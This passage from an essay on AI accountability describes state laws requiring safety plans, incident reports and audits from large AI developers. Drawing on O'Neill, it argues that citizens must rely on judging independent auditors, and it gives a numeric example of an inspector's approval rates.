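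States are beginning to require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reported in November that New York would require similar plans from 1 January 2027, with incident reports due within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster described an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

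These laws give officials much more evidence than they give citizens. Companies send their incident reports to the state. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but without the companies' names, so readers may learn whether AI in general has become safer or more dangerous without being able to compare developers. The laws also concern severe dangers from the largest developers, so a hospital's sepsis alert or a landlord's screening program can be wrong every day without leading to a report under any of them.

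### Relying on others to judge

Even if AI companies disclosed everything, few people would have the time or training to read it. O'Neill argues that accountability systems should both make institutions behave better and give non-experts evidence they can use, and that many do the second badly. Her example is the medical consent form, which a patient can sign without understanding it. A 200-page safety plan for an AI model could likewise satisfy the law without helping the public understand the model's risks.

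Most people must therefore decide whom to believe about AI. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge has reproduced, O'Neill says that every guarantee is incomplete and that at some point we must trust the people who check on others. But it is easier to judge an auditor than a neural network. A citizen can find out who pays the auditor, whether the company chose it, whether it is allowed to see unpublished records, and whether it has ever published a finding that its client disliked.

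A good inspector can help people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones without any technical knowledge. Suppose an inspector approves 95% of reliable systems and 20% of unreliable ones. Someone who trusts whatever the inspector approves will trust reliable systems 75 percentage points more often than unreliable ones. If the inspector comes under pressure to help the industry grow and starts approving 80% of unreliable systems, the difference shrinks to 15 points. The person is still following a sensible rule, but will now trust far more unreliable systems and have no way of knowing it until the failures become public.
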